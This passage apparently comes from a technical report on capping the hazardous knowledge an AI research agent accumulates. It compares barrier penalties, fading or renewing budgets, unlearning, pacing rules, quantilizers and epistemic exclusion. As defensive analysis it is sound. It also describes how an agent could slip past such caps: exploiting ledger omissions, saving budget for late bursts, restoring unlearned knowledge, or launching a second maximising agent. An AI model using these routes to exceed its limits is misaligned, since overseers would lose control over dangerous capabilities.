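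In one of their experiments, however, a barrier did keep an agent well away from its limit. A simulated robot collected apples among bombs, and the limit allowed an average of one bomb per attempt. Under an older method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the robot's average rose from about 0.8 bombs to about 1, while under the barrier method it fell to about 0.25. With either method, the robot earned almost as much reward as robots with no limit. The slack formula accounts for the difference. Hitting more bombs brought the robot almost no extra reward, and when the marginal value is close to zero, even a weak barrier leaves a lot of slack. A research agent is in this position only if it has less hazardous ways to do the same work.

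The method did much worse in a later comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, finishing above the limit in eight of nine tasks. An infinite penalty can fail this way because training changes the policy in discrete steps. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the barrier pushes a policy back from the limit only if the steps are small enough not to cross it. Past the limit, the logarithm is undefined. If a program kept using the formula for its slope, the sign would flip and the penalty would push the policy further over. Belouadah and colleagues also point out that the method has to start from a policy that is already within the limit.

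### What later barrier methods report

Later researchers have mostly tried to prevent violations during training, which a knowledge budget also requires.

In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) used a barrier to limit how much each update could raise a robot's expected cost. In 11 of 12 tasks, at most 4% of the policies tried during training were unsafe. In the twelfth, 34% were, but even training for safety alone had not produced a safe policy there. This caution often reduced performance. On one navigation task, the method achieved 48% of an unconstrained robot's return, while a method that adjusts a penalty on cost achieved 83% but had unsafe policies about half the time. Sikchi and colleagues present the barrier's strength as a way to control caution, and a stronger barrier did produce more conservative policies.

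In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) prove a guarantee for an existing logarithmic-barrier algorithm. With high probability, every policy it tries keeps expected cost within the limit, though individual runs can still exceed it. The last policy is close to the best permitted one, apart from an error that depends on what the policy network can represent. Halving the remaining error takes roughly 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times for a leading method that keeps violations at zero only on average.

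*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agents stayed within the limit but used nearly all of it. On four walking and running tasks, the final cost was between 94% and 96% of the limit, and the return was the highest of the five methods compared. Weakening the barrier penalty raised both return and cost.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar method for language models, which trains the model with a softened logarithmic barrier and sharpens the barrier as training proceeds. In the ideal case, the model reaches the same constrained optimum it would have reached with a plain limit.

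A barrier's success in these papers is therefore weak evidence that it would keep a research agent away from its limit. Like Fan and colleagues, most of the designers count any distance left before the limit as lost reward. An operator who wants that distance would have to leave the barrier strong and accept the lost reward.

### Barriers with a finite top

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that the logarithmic barrier, whose penalty becomes infinite at the limit, also makes training unstable near the limit because its slope becomes very steep. The paper instead uses a bounded penalty that starts to rise before the limit.

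Yang and colleagues make a similar change. Their barrier has strength 1/τ and follows the logarithm until the slack falls to 1/τ². After that it is a straight line, with a constant penalty of τ per unit. In the running example with τ = 6, the agent stops at about 59.97. If research becomes ten times as valuable, each unit at the limit is worth 48, more than the penalty of 6, so the agent passes the limit and stops at 95, beyond the threshold of 80.

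According to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most existing penalties start only once the agent has broken the limit, so they give it no incentive to stay well below it. The paper proposes a penalty that adapts to cost and rewards safer actions before the agent breaks the limit.

A charge for overshoot can still enforce the limit exactly. Milosevic and colleagues prove that if the reward and cost are suitably curved and the charge per unit exceeds the shadow price, the agent stops where a hard limit would stop it. In the running example, the shadow price is 4.8, and a charge of 30 holds the agent at 60. If the value rises tenfold, the shadow price becomes 48, and despite the charge the agent continues to 75, which is 5 units from the threshold.

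### A constant price, and when a cap is better

The simplest penalty is a constant amount per unit, with no limit. Like the penalty of 4.8 in the earlier discussion of shadow prices, it works only while the operator's estimate of research value is right. A penalty of 6 per unit stops the agent at 50 units, but if research becomes ten times as valuable, the agent continues to 95.

| Rule | Final stock | With tenfold value | With hundredfold value |
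|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Limit of 60 with a logarithmic barrier, μ = 48 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 59.9 |
| Price of 6, no limit | 50 | 95 | 99.5 |

Economists have studied the choice between a price and a cap since Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which asks whether a regulator who is unsure what an activity is worth should fix its price or its quantity. Both the marginal value and the marginal harm are straight lines in his basic model. In the terms used here, the expected advantage of a price over a cap is

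σ²(b − d) / 2b²

where b is the rate at which each further unit loses research value, d is the rate at which each further unit becomes more harmful, and σ² is the variance of the operator's error about the marginal value. The price is better when b is larger than d, and the cap is better when d is larger.

In the running example, b is 0.12. Suppose the marginal value is equally likely to be 1.2 higher or 1.2 lower than expected, so σ² is 1.44. A cap of 50 always stops the agent at 50, while a price of 6 stops it at 40 or 60. If harm grows gently, with d = 0.02, the price is better by 5 units of value, because the agent does more research when research is worth more. If harm grows steeply, with d = 1, the cap is better by 44 units.

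Harm from a forbidden capability is close to zero until the agent's knowledge reaches a threshold, and catastrophic beyond it. If the operator doesn't know exactly where the threshold is, expected harm rises more gradually, but still steeply. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100 units of knowledge, and crossing it would do 100,000 units of harm. Each unit of knowledge up to 60 adds no expected harm, but each unit from 60 to 100 adds 2,500, while its research value is below 5. The operator should therefore cap the agent's knowledge at 60 units.

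A penalty can still be useful inside a hard limit, and a logarithmic barrier combines the two. With 10 units left before the limit and a barrier weight of μ = 48, spending 5 more units adds 33 to the penalty. If each project needed those 5 units, the agent would reject a crop treatment worth 20 and accept a vaccine worth 200, whereas a plain limit would allow either. This works only if the reward reflects what the research is worth, because an agent that overrated the crop treatment tenfold would accept it too.

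### A penalty that keeps pace with the reward

To hold the slack at 10 in the running example, μ has to be 10 times the marginal value at a stock of 50. So μ has to be 60 at first and 600 after the value rises tenfold. A designer could automate the adjustment by dividing all rewards by a running measure of their size before adding the barrier.

But if μ follows the value of research perfectly, the agent always stops at 50, as it would under a plain limit of 50. The plain limit also needs no estimate of research value, whereas the adjusted barrier fails if its estimate lags. The barrier has an advantage only if it adjusts to the general level of rewards rather than to each project. An exceptional project can then use more of the budget than an ordinary one, but the operator again has to accept a smaller gap afterwards.

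Another way to keep an agent away from the limit is to reward it for acting unpredictably. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies controllers that receive a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. Near a hazard, many random actions would be fatal, so such a controller tends to stay farther away, where more actions are safe. With a large enough penalty for violations, it stays approximately safe even if it doesn't know in advance which actions are safe. But the bonus has the same weakness as the barrier. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the controller's choices as dividing the bonus by ten, so more valuable research would again draw the agent closer to the limit.

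### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the agent may approach instead of charging it for being close. Engineers use the idea to keep machines within safe bounds. Applied to a budget, the simplest version requires that

next slack ≥ (1 − α) × current slack

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, no step may use more than a tenth of what is left. The slack can never reach zero, whatever the agent does.

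An agent that always takes the largest permitted step starts with 6 units and then has to slow down:

| Steps taken | Slack | Largest next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The value of the research doesn't appear in this rule, so even if the research becomes a hundred times as valuable, an agent that has taken 10 steps still has at least 20.9 units of slack. That slack remains if the operator then ends the project for good. If the project continues, the agent keeps approaching the limit more and more slowly, and its slack falls by a factor of ten about every 22 steps.

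The guarantee depends on what counts as a step. The agent in the table takes 40 days to bring its slack down to 0.9 at one step a day, but less than two days at one step an hour. An operator should therefore tie the rule to time or to completed reviews, because an agent could otherwise approach the limit faster by dividing the same work into more steps.

If the work can't be divided, the rule may stop the agent very early. A project with a charge of 5 requires a slack of at least 50. An agent that has only such projects can do three, which reduces its slack to 45, and then has to stop with three quarters of its budget unspent. In the running example, the research value would be 166.5 instead of 504.

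*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes three ways to use these functions. A designer can add them to the reward, use them as constraints during training, or use them in a filter that blocks or corrects unsafe actions before they are carried out. According to the review, adding them to the reward gives only soft protection, because violations can still occur early in training or in unfamiliar conditions. A badly chosen weight on the added term either fails to prevent violations or makes the agent too cautious. The filter makes the most sense for a knowledge budget because any refusal has to come before the agent learns anything.

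Milosevic and colleagues' method, C3PO, applies a rule of the same form to training. It penalises any update that would raise the policy's expected cost by more than 5% of the remaining slack. They describe the result as a barrier that recedes as the policy approaches it. They slow the approach because a policy that reaches the limit too early may get stuck there with a poor reward. They designed the method to reach the best policy at the limit, and regard the gap a fixed barrier leaves as a bias. An operator who wanted a permanent gap of 10 units could apply the same rule with a limit of 50 instead of 60, but that is a fixed margin with a slower approach.

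### Distance from the wrong line

All these penalties and filters use the slack recorded in the ledger, and a barrier is most sensitive to errors in that figure when the true slack is smallest. With μ = 48 and a true slack of 8, an error of 1 unit either way puts the price between 5.3 and 6.9. With a true slack of 2, the same error puts it between 16 and 48.

Random errors of this kind are partly manageable. Ni and Kamgarpour estimate the slack by averaging over many runs, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates it from people's yes-or-no judgements. In a simple test, Sikchi and colleagues' barrier method broke the limit less often than two rivals when it had few samples to estimate the quantity being limited. More data would help in all these cases, because the estimates are either right on average or get closer to the right number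 as data is added.

More data doesn't help when the ledger leaves something out, as in the earlier example of findings that complete one another. With a limit of 60 and μ = 48, the agent's best choice is to stop after 25 findings, just as its true stock reaches the threshold of 80. Its ledger then shows 10 units unspent, slightly more than the barrier left when the ledger was accurate. A stronger barrier would have stopped the agent sooner, but an operator who saw 10 unspent units would have no reason to strengthen the barrier.

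## Can budgets that decay or renew over time be safe?

The barrier in the last example failed because the ledger accidentally left out some of the agent's knowledge, and a budget that decays or renews leaves out old knowledge deliberately. Operators could understandably want such a budget, because a permanent limit of 60 units ends an agent's work on a subject once it has learned that much, however good the next project is, and most other laboratory budgets refill every year.

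A designer could let old charges shrink over time, count only recent charges, or grant an allowance that expires at the end of each period. Changing how the budget is counted doesn't change what the agent knows, so all three designs have the same weakness. A limit that falls over time has it too, although it looks stricter.

### Old charges that fade

A fading ledger is an account in which old charges gradually disappear, whether or not the agent forgets what it learned. Suppose the agent has learned 60 units and forgets nothing, while a tenth of the ledger fades each year. In the first year the ledger drops to 54, and the agent learns 6 more units, which brings the ledger back to 60. The agent now holds 66 units. If this repeats every year, the agent holds 84 units after the fourth year, which is past the threshold of 80, even though the ledger has never exceeded 60.

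If a fraction f of the ledger fades each year, the agent can learn fB new units a year, so the margin lasts

(T − B) / fB years

With f at 0.1, that is 20/6, or about 3.3 years. Halving the rate doubles the time, so the agent passes the threshold in the seventh year instead of the fourth. In both cases it then continues to 100, where research value peaks, as it would with no limit.

An operator can create a fading ledger without meaning to, because reinforcement learning often discounts future costs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, show the agent a remaining balance that follows the rule

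next balance = (current balance − charge) / γ

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, this is an ordinary ledger. If γ is 0.9 and the balance is 60, a charge of 6 leaves 54, and dividing by 0.9 brings the balance back to 60. The agent can therefore spend 6 units at every step for as long as the run lasts. With one step a year, an agent that starts with no knowledge passes 80 in the fourteenth year. Sootla and colleagues' runs have a fixed number of steps, which limits the total, but a research agent may have no fixed end.

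Some information matters less as it ages. Privacy researchers have proposed "decayed privacy", under which a person's old data eventually stop counting as private. The nearest equivalent for a research agent may be a finding about a software flaw that the manufacturer later repairs. Once every user has installed the repair, which could take a month or never happen, the finding is of little use in an attack, and the operator should remove its charge from the budget. Other findings, such as how a virus enters a cell, don't expire on any schedule.

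### Windows that count only recent charges

A sliding window counts only the charges from the most recent period. Suppose the agent may learn up to 60 units in any five-year period. The table compares an agent that spreads its learning evenly with one that learns 60 units as soon as the rule permits.

| Year | Stock at 12 units a year | Stock at 60 units in years one and six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 |
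| 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 72 | 120 |
| 7 | 84 | 120 |

The even learner passes the threshold in the seventh year. The fast learner passes it in the sixth, when its first 60 units drop out of the count. An ideal maximiser in the running example would take only 40 of the second 60 units and stop at 100, still 20 past the threshold.

A sliding window does prevent one abuse. If the budget refilled on a fixed date every five years, an agent could learn 60 units in the last week of one period and another 60 in the first week of the next. A sliding window would count both amounts against the same budget.

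Privacy researchers use the same rule for services that publish statistics indefinitely, such as the number of cars on each road. *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2014) defined w-event privacy, which protects anything a person does within w consecutive time steps. The service adds noise to each published figure and keeps the total ε it spends in any w consecutive steps within a fixed budget. If the steps are hours and w is 24, the figures reveal little about a commuter's travel on any one day, but they may reveal more about a route the commuter takes every day for a year.

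Kellaris and colleagues accept this gap because hiding everything a person ever does in an endless stream would take infinite noise, which would make the statistics useless. To get as much as possible from the budget within the window, their methods skip publishing a figure that has barely changed and save its budget for later. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) goes further and lets one time slot borrow budget from later slots.

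The compromise works for a traffic service because a single trip can be worth protecting by itself. A forbidden capability depends on everything the agent has learned, so a knowledge budget needs a window that never ends. Every charge then stays in the total, as every privacy loss does in the privacy filters described earlier.

### Apple's daily refill

A small budget per day can hide a very large total. Apple collects some information about how people use its devices, including which emoji they type, and adds noise to protect their privacy. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the software to find out how much privacy loss it permitted. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is typical of the research literature. But the software added to the budget every day:

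| Type of data | Items added per day | ε per item | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The daily total is an ε of 16, which lets the probability of a given answer change by a factor of almost nine million, so even one day's guarantee is weak. Over a year the permitted total reaches 5,840. The links feature did not appear to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. The maximum was 14 a day on the iPhone version that Tang and colleagues examined.

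Unused budget also carried over. In one of their examples, a person types no emoji for 20 days and builds up a balance of 20. If they then type two emoji in each of ten languages, the software sends ten items on the first day and ten on the next. The daily figure therefore set how fast the budget refilled, and the software could exceed it on any given day. Apple could also raise the rate without telling users. A test version of iOS 11 allowed at least 29 more per day than the earlier systems.

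Access Now, a digital rights organisation, objects that a privacy budget means something only if it is permanent. Apple could partly answer that it attaches no identifiers to the data and keeps the data for at most three months, according to its *Differential Privacy Overview*. If Apple can't tell which items came from the same person, it can't easily combine them, though Tang and colleagues leave open how much protection this adds. In the research equivalent, agents couldn't connect one another's findings, and the operator would destroy the findings every three months. Refilling the agents' budget might then be reasonable, but only because the earlier findings had been destroyed.

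### Limits that fall over time

An operator who expects better tools to lower the threshold might announce a falling limit, such as 60 this year, 50 next year and 40 from the third year on. Its effect depends on what happens to an agent that already holds more than the new limit.

If the limit falls to 40 units in the third year and the rule makes no exceptions, an agent with 60 units has to forget 20 or break the rule. An agent that can't forget and must never break the rule has to stop at 40 from the start, so the schedule has the same effect as a permanent limit of 40.

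If agents may keep what they have already learned, the early limits matter a great deal. An agent that learns 20 units a year reaches 40 at the end of the second year and must stop, with a research value of 384. An agent that foresees the falling limit learns 60 units in the first year and ends with a value of 504. Announcing the schedule therefore gives the agent a reason to learn 50% more, and sooner. Trained agents may not plan that far ahead, but the people who run them probably will.

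The operator could cut the limit without warning. That avoids the rush the first time, but afterwards everyone has reason to expect another cut and to spend their budget before it comes.

Researchers also change limits while training robots. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a loose limit and tightens it. Its example is a robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. If the robot has to avoid collisions from the beginning, it may settle for a long detour. If it can ignore them at first, it may find a direct route and then learn to follow that route safely. A robot can stop hitting obstacles, but a research agent trained this way would keep the hazardous knowledge it picked up in the loose phase.

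Simmer, a method by Sootla and colleagues, does the opposite, starting with a strict budget and raising it towards the target. They had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training. A controller raises the budget if the robot's recent cost is well below it and lowers the budget if the cost is well above it.

A rising limit suits a knowledge budget much better. Suppose every charge is half what it should be. An agent with a limit of 60 could then pass the threshold of 80 before anyone noticed. If the operator instead starts with a limit of 20 and tests the agent before raising it, the test will show a true stock of 40, and the operator can correct the charges while the agent is still well short of the threshold. Simmer's controller can also lower the limit, but this is less useful because it doesn't remove the extra 20 units the agent already has.

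### Allowances that expire

Suppose the agent gets 12 units each year and loses any it hasn't used by 31 December. It then has no reason to save units past that date. Under a permanent budget, a unit spent on a poor project is no longer available for a better one. A unit about to expire has no other use, so the agent will spend it on anything that adds value, however little.

For example, imagine that an agent has 12 units of knowledge left in December, and the only available project is worth 10 and would use all of them. Next year it can choose from three projects that are worth 100 and use 8 units each. If its leftover units expire, it does the poor project now and has enough units for only one good project next year, for a total value of 110 from 20 units. If it could carry the 12 units over, it would skip the poor project and do all three good ones, for a total value of 300 from 24 units.

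Purchasing by the United States government provides evidence that expiring budgets encourage this sort of spending. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that federal spending on purchases in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. By that figure, nearly 9% of the year's spending fell in one week, compared with about 2% if agencies had spread it evenly. Information technology projects bought at the end of the year also received substantially lower quality ratings. A research agent with an expiring budget would have the same incentive, but officials also have motives that an agent lacks, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

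Liebman and Mahoney also examined the benefits of letting agencies keep unused money for the following year. A summary of their work by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business adds the conditions that Congress not take the saved money for other purposes or cut later budgets by the amount saved. Without those commitments, agencies would probably refuse to save.

The operator of a knowledge budget can't safely make the same commitments, because they need to be able to cancel unspent budget if the threshold falls. But if the agent's managers expect to lose whatever they save, they have a reason to spend it quickly, as officials do in the last week of the year.

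Letting allowances carry over doesn't solve the underlying problem either. At 12 units a year, the stock still passes 80 in the seventh year, even if the agent chooses every project well. And an agent that saves for five years can learn 60 units at once. A permanent total without deadlines keeps the stock from growing past the limit and removes the year-end rush.

### When the knowledge really goes

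Renewing the budget makes sense to the extent that the agent loses the knowledge. Suppose the total on the ledger falls by 10% a year and the agent also forgets 10% of its stock. The stock falls from 60 to 54, then the agent learns 6 more units, so the stock never exceeds 60. If the agent forgets only 5% a year but still learns 6 units, the stock passes the threshold of 80 in the eighth year. The agent has to forget at least 7.5% a year for the stock to stay below 80, and at 7.5% the stock still rises towards it.

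An operator therefore needs to know how much the agent has forgotten. The field of machine unlearning studies how to remove particular information from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026. The strictest standard, exact unlearning, requires unlearning to produce the same distribution of models as training from scratch without the unwanted data. Most practical methods instead adjust the existing model so that it does badly on the unwanted material and well on everything else.

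Xu and colleagues distinguish several operations that people might call forgetting:

| Operation | What it does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | Removes a source record | Its influence on a model trained on it |
| State deletion | Removes an item from memory, a search index or a cache | Copies and summaries elsewhere |
| Behavioural suppression | Blocks an answer | The knowledge behind the answer |
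| Parametric unlearning | Changes the model's weights to remove the knowledge | Knowledge that the tests missed |

A model that has learned to refuse questions about a virus should therefore get no budget back.

Changes to the weights are often shallow too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that earlier studies restored removed knowledge with only a small amount of data. Some put the data in the model's prompt, and others trained the model further on it. Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that even training on apparently harmless, unrelated data could bring removed knowledge back. An operator who continued to train an agent for ordinary reasons could therefore restore knowledge already removed from the ledger.

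The danger is that the agent uses the freed budget to learn something new while the old knowledge can still be recovered. Suppose an agent has 60 units of knowledge and the operator appears to remove 20 of them. The ledger drops to 40, and the agent learns 20 different units. If someone then steals the agent and restores the old 20, the thief has 80 units, which is enough for the forbidden capability.

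A better rule would base the refund on how much work the removal adds before the agent can reach the threshold. If each unit takes a day to learn, the agent was 20 days from the threshold before the removal. If a thief can restore the lost units with one day of training, the agent is now 21 days away, so the operator should refund one unit instead of 20. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) is one attempt to make removal harder to undo. A method that made recovery take ten days would justify a refund of ten units.

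Xu and colleagues accept a claim that information has been removed only if it stays gone along every route by which it could return, under every attack the evaluators try, and at every later check. If the evaluators skip one of these tests, the claim remains unsupported. The review concludes that tests of models don't yet provide enough evidence of removal from whole systems that keep changing.

### What deleting the agent's notes removes

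Some research agents never change their weights and store everything they learn in files. If the operator deletes all the files and restarts the original model, the agent returns to its starting stock of knowledge. This is much more reliable than editing a model, as long as the operator finds every file.

Xu and colleagues list places where information can survive, including document collections, search indexes, long-term memories, caches, connected tools and records of earlier runs. A summary the agent wrote from a deleted note may contain the same finding, as may other agents' files and newer models trained on the agent's logs.

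The ledger creates another difficulty because the records behind its charges contain the findings. The operator could delete those records and keep only the charges, but then nobody could later check whether a charge had been too low.

Published results are harder still, because the research is meant to produce something people keep. If the agent's findings are in a public paper, it can reread them within minutes of the deletion, so the operator should leave their charges on the ledger. If the operator deletes the results as well, the research loses value. In the running example, going from 60 units back to 40 reduces that value from 504 to 384. Deletion works best when the useful product doesn't reveal the hazardous knowledge behind it. For example, a factory might be able to make a new medicine without seeing the agent's notes on the virus the medicine treats.

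Old copies of the agent can also make a renewed budget unsafe. Suppose the operator wipes an agent every five years and it learns a different 60 units each time. A thief with copies from years five and ten has 120 units, although the agent never held more than 60. Before renewing the budget, the operator would need to be confident that nobody had kept an earlier copy, including in a backup.

Even with perfect deletion, a maximiser can spend most of its time at its limit. If the agent learns its 60 units in the first month after each wipe, it holds all of them for 59 of every 60 months. A thief who arrives at a random time will almost certainly find 60 units, compared with 30 on average if the agent learned at an even rate.

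### Spreading a permanent budget over time

A pacing rule makes the agent learn more slowly without refilling the budget. In the simplest version, no step may use more than

remaining budget / remaining steps

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, a filter for simulated cars built around this rule. The budget limits risk, measured mainly by how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The filter calculates the current allowance and reduces it further when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the car's next action would exceed the allowance, the filter substitutes a safer one.

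Tomashevskiy tested the same driving policy with and without the filter on four tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The filter reduced the average collision rate by about 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reductions for individual tasks ranged from 84% to 96%.

However, the cars also came closer to danger. The minimum distance was smaller with the filter in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic. Tomashevskiy argues that the filter intervenes selectively, letting cars use small gaps when that is safe. If so, the filter helps an agent operate near the limit without crossing it, but doesn't keep the agent away from the limit.

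The distances may be unreliable. In the merging task, several repeat the digits of the collision rates, such as 19.92 for a distance and 0.1992 for a collision rate, which may be a copying error. The main results also give distances for "average" traffic change that the appendix lists under "high".

The guarantee that every step stays within its allowance assumes that a safe enough alternative always exists. On a busy road it may not, because braking can also cause a crash. A research agent nearly always has one, because it can skip a step and learn nothing. The total also stays within the budget, because no allowance can exceed what remains. Both results require the operator to know each step's charge before the agent acts.

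With a budget of 60 units and a project of 60 weeks, the agent is allowed to learn 1 unit in the first week. If it uses its full allowance every week, the allowance stays at 1 and the ledger reaches 60 in the last week. The control barrier function discussed earlier instead lets an agent use a fixed share of what is left, so the agent never finishes the budget.

Pacing gives the operator time to find mistakes. If evaluators discover in week 30 that the threshold has fallen, a paced agent has at most 30 units, so the operator can still cut the limit to 40 without putting the agent over it.

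The rule is less effective when an agent saves its budget. If the agent learns nothing for 50 weeks, its allowance rises to 6 units a week for the remaining ten. If it learns nothing for 59 weeks, it may learn all 60 units in the last week, leaving no time for a check.

Large projects can force an agent into this pattern. If every worthwhile project uses 5 units, the first weekly allowance of 1 unit is too small. The agent has to wait until week 49, when 60 units divided by the 12 remaining weeks gives an allowance of 5. It can then do one project a week and use the whole budget, but it learns everything in the last fifth of the time. The operator could instead give the agent 1 unit a week and let it save up to 5. The agent would then do a project every five weeks, and evaluators could test it after each one.

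## Can the agent's goal be changed so that it leaves budget unspent?

Under a margin or a pacing rule, every extra unit of knowledge still adds to the agent's reward, so the agent takes whatever the rule permits. A different goal could remove that incentive. The operator could give the agent a task it can finish, have it select from plans that trusted researchers might choose, make it avoid certain knowledge, or require it to use as little of the budget as it reasonably can.

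### Tasks that can be finished

Suppose the operator needs one particular vaccine, which is complete at a research value of 384. In the running example, this takes a stock of 40 and leaves 20 of the 60 units unspent. A maximiser would have produced a research value of 504, so the operator gives up 120, or 24% of that value.

The agent needs a reason to stop there. If it earns 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, every stock from 40 to 60 earns the same reward, and it may as well go on to 60. The operator can fix this by swapping the goal and the constraint:

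minimise c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N subject to research value ≥ 384

The limit of 60 still applies as a second constraint. Gaining knowledge now counts against the agent's goal, and the argument behind the boundary theorem helps the operator, because under the best policy the agent does just enough research to finish.

This goal also handles two problems that the barrier penalty did not. If each unit of knowledge becomes ten times as valuable, the agent needs only about 3.3 units to reach 384, whereas under the barrier penalty it moved closer to the limit. In the example of findings that complete one another, the agent stops after 15 findings with a true stock of 40.5, although its ledger records only 30. The ledger's error does little harm because the agent stops when the research is good enough, but this relies on the running example's assumption that research value depends on the true stock.

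The problem arises when the agent can't be sure it has finished. Suppose the real value of the work is normally distributed around the formula's value, with a standard deviation of 40.

| Stock | Chance that the task is complete |
|---|---|
| 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 60 | 99.9% |

An agent that maximises its chance of success will spend the last 10 units to gain 5 percentage points. The operator can instead ask for a 95% chance of success using as few units as possible, and the agent then stops at 50. Independent testing leaves even more of the budget unspent. The agent hands over its work at 40 units and continues only if the vaccine fails the test. Half the runs end there, and the others need about 45 units on average.

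New tasks can still use up the budget. After the vaccine, three more tasks worth 40 each would have charges of about 5.8, 6.6 and 7.6, which together use all 20 remaining units. The pressure on the limit then comes from the people assigning the work, not from the agent. This is still an improvement, because someone has to decide that each task is worth its charge, but a laboratory that never turns down a task will still spend the whole budget.

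An agent that can write software might also finish its task by launching a second agent that maximises research value. The lowest-charge goal discourages this only if the ledger covers the second agent's findings too.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer for goals that leave out something the operator cares about. In her abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and might cause a crash because avoiding one isn't part of its goal.

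A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the operator trusts, such as the research plans that careful scientists would choose. It ranks the plans by expected value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the trusted distribution / q

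When q is 0.1, the quantilizer discards the lower nine tenths of the plans, which makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before. The expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold. If one trusted plan in 10,000 would take the agent past the threshold, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 1,000 runs. A maximiser would choose that plan every time if it expected that plan to produce the most research.

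The bound holds even if nobody measures the cost. It covers the agent's true stock, including anything missing from the ledger, so it is unusually useful when charges are unreliable.

However, the bound doesn't guarantee any unspent budget. Suppose the trusted plans would leave the agent with anything from 0 to 60 units, all equally likely:

| Plans sampled | Final stock | Average stock | Average research value |
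|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 to 60 | 30 | 288 |
| Top half | 30 to 60 | 45 | 414 |
| Top tenth | 54 to 60 | 57 | 489 |
| Top hundredth | 59.4 to 60 | 59.7 | 503 |

The top tenth of plans leaves only 3 units unspent on average, because the plans with the most research value also use the most budget. If the trusted scientists never used more than 40 units, the top tenth would use 38 on average. A quantilizer's restraint comes from the people it imitates, so the operator has to find people who leave budget unspent.

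The guarantee weakens over many steps, at a rate that depends on the kind of cost. Suppose a dangerous project takes four particular steps in a row, and trusted scientists would take each one a tenth of the time. They would complete the sequence once in 10,000 attempts. If each step also ranks in the top tenth, a quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step will take all four every time. In general, n separate choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)ⁿ.

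The bound grows more slowly when charges add up across steps. If the trusted distribution has an expected charge of at most 0.1 units at every step, whatever happened before, the quantilizer's expected charge is at most 1 unit per step. But after 80 steps the bound on the total reaches the threshold of 80 units, so the agent still needs a limit on its total charge.

The operator can avoid the multiplication by having the agent choose a whole project plan at once, including how it will respond to results, so that the factor of ten applies once to the entire project. This requires a trusted distribution over complete projects, which is much harder to obtain than one over next steps, and the factors still multiply over a long series of projects.

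A quantilizer limits research most when the best ideas are unusual. It rarely chooses plans that few trusted scientists would think of, whether those plans would lead to a breakthrough or a hidden disaster. For example, if only one trusted scientist in a million would think of a brilliant plan, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will choose it, on average, at most once in 100,000 runs.

### Excluding the knowledge itself

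*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. Ideally the exclusion would be reflectively stable, meaning the AI wouldn't want to remove it even if it could. For a research agent, the excluded part would be whatever leads to the forbidden capability.

Removing the agent's interest in pathogens would not be enough, because a maximiser with no limit passes the threshold even without that interest. The exclusion has to hold even when the excluded knowledge would help the research.

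That is hard because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how one could build an excellent mathematician that never knows whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111 and avoid adding up the digits of 333, since they come to 9 and any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. Both are ordinary arithmetic, and a mathematician who avoided them everywhere would not be excellent.

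The same thing happens with research findings. If a dangerous fact follows from two permitted ones, the operator has to remove one of the two or somehow stop the agent from combining them. If five different pairs each imply the fact, the operator has to do this for all five, and the removed findings may themselves follow from others. To block Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, an operator would have had to withhold ordinary medical results about blood viscosity.

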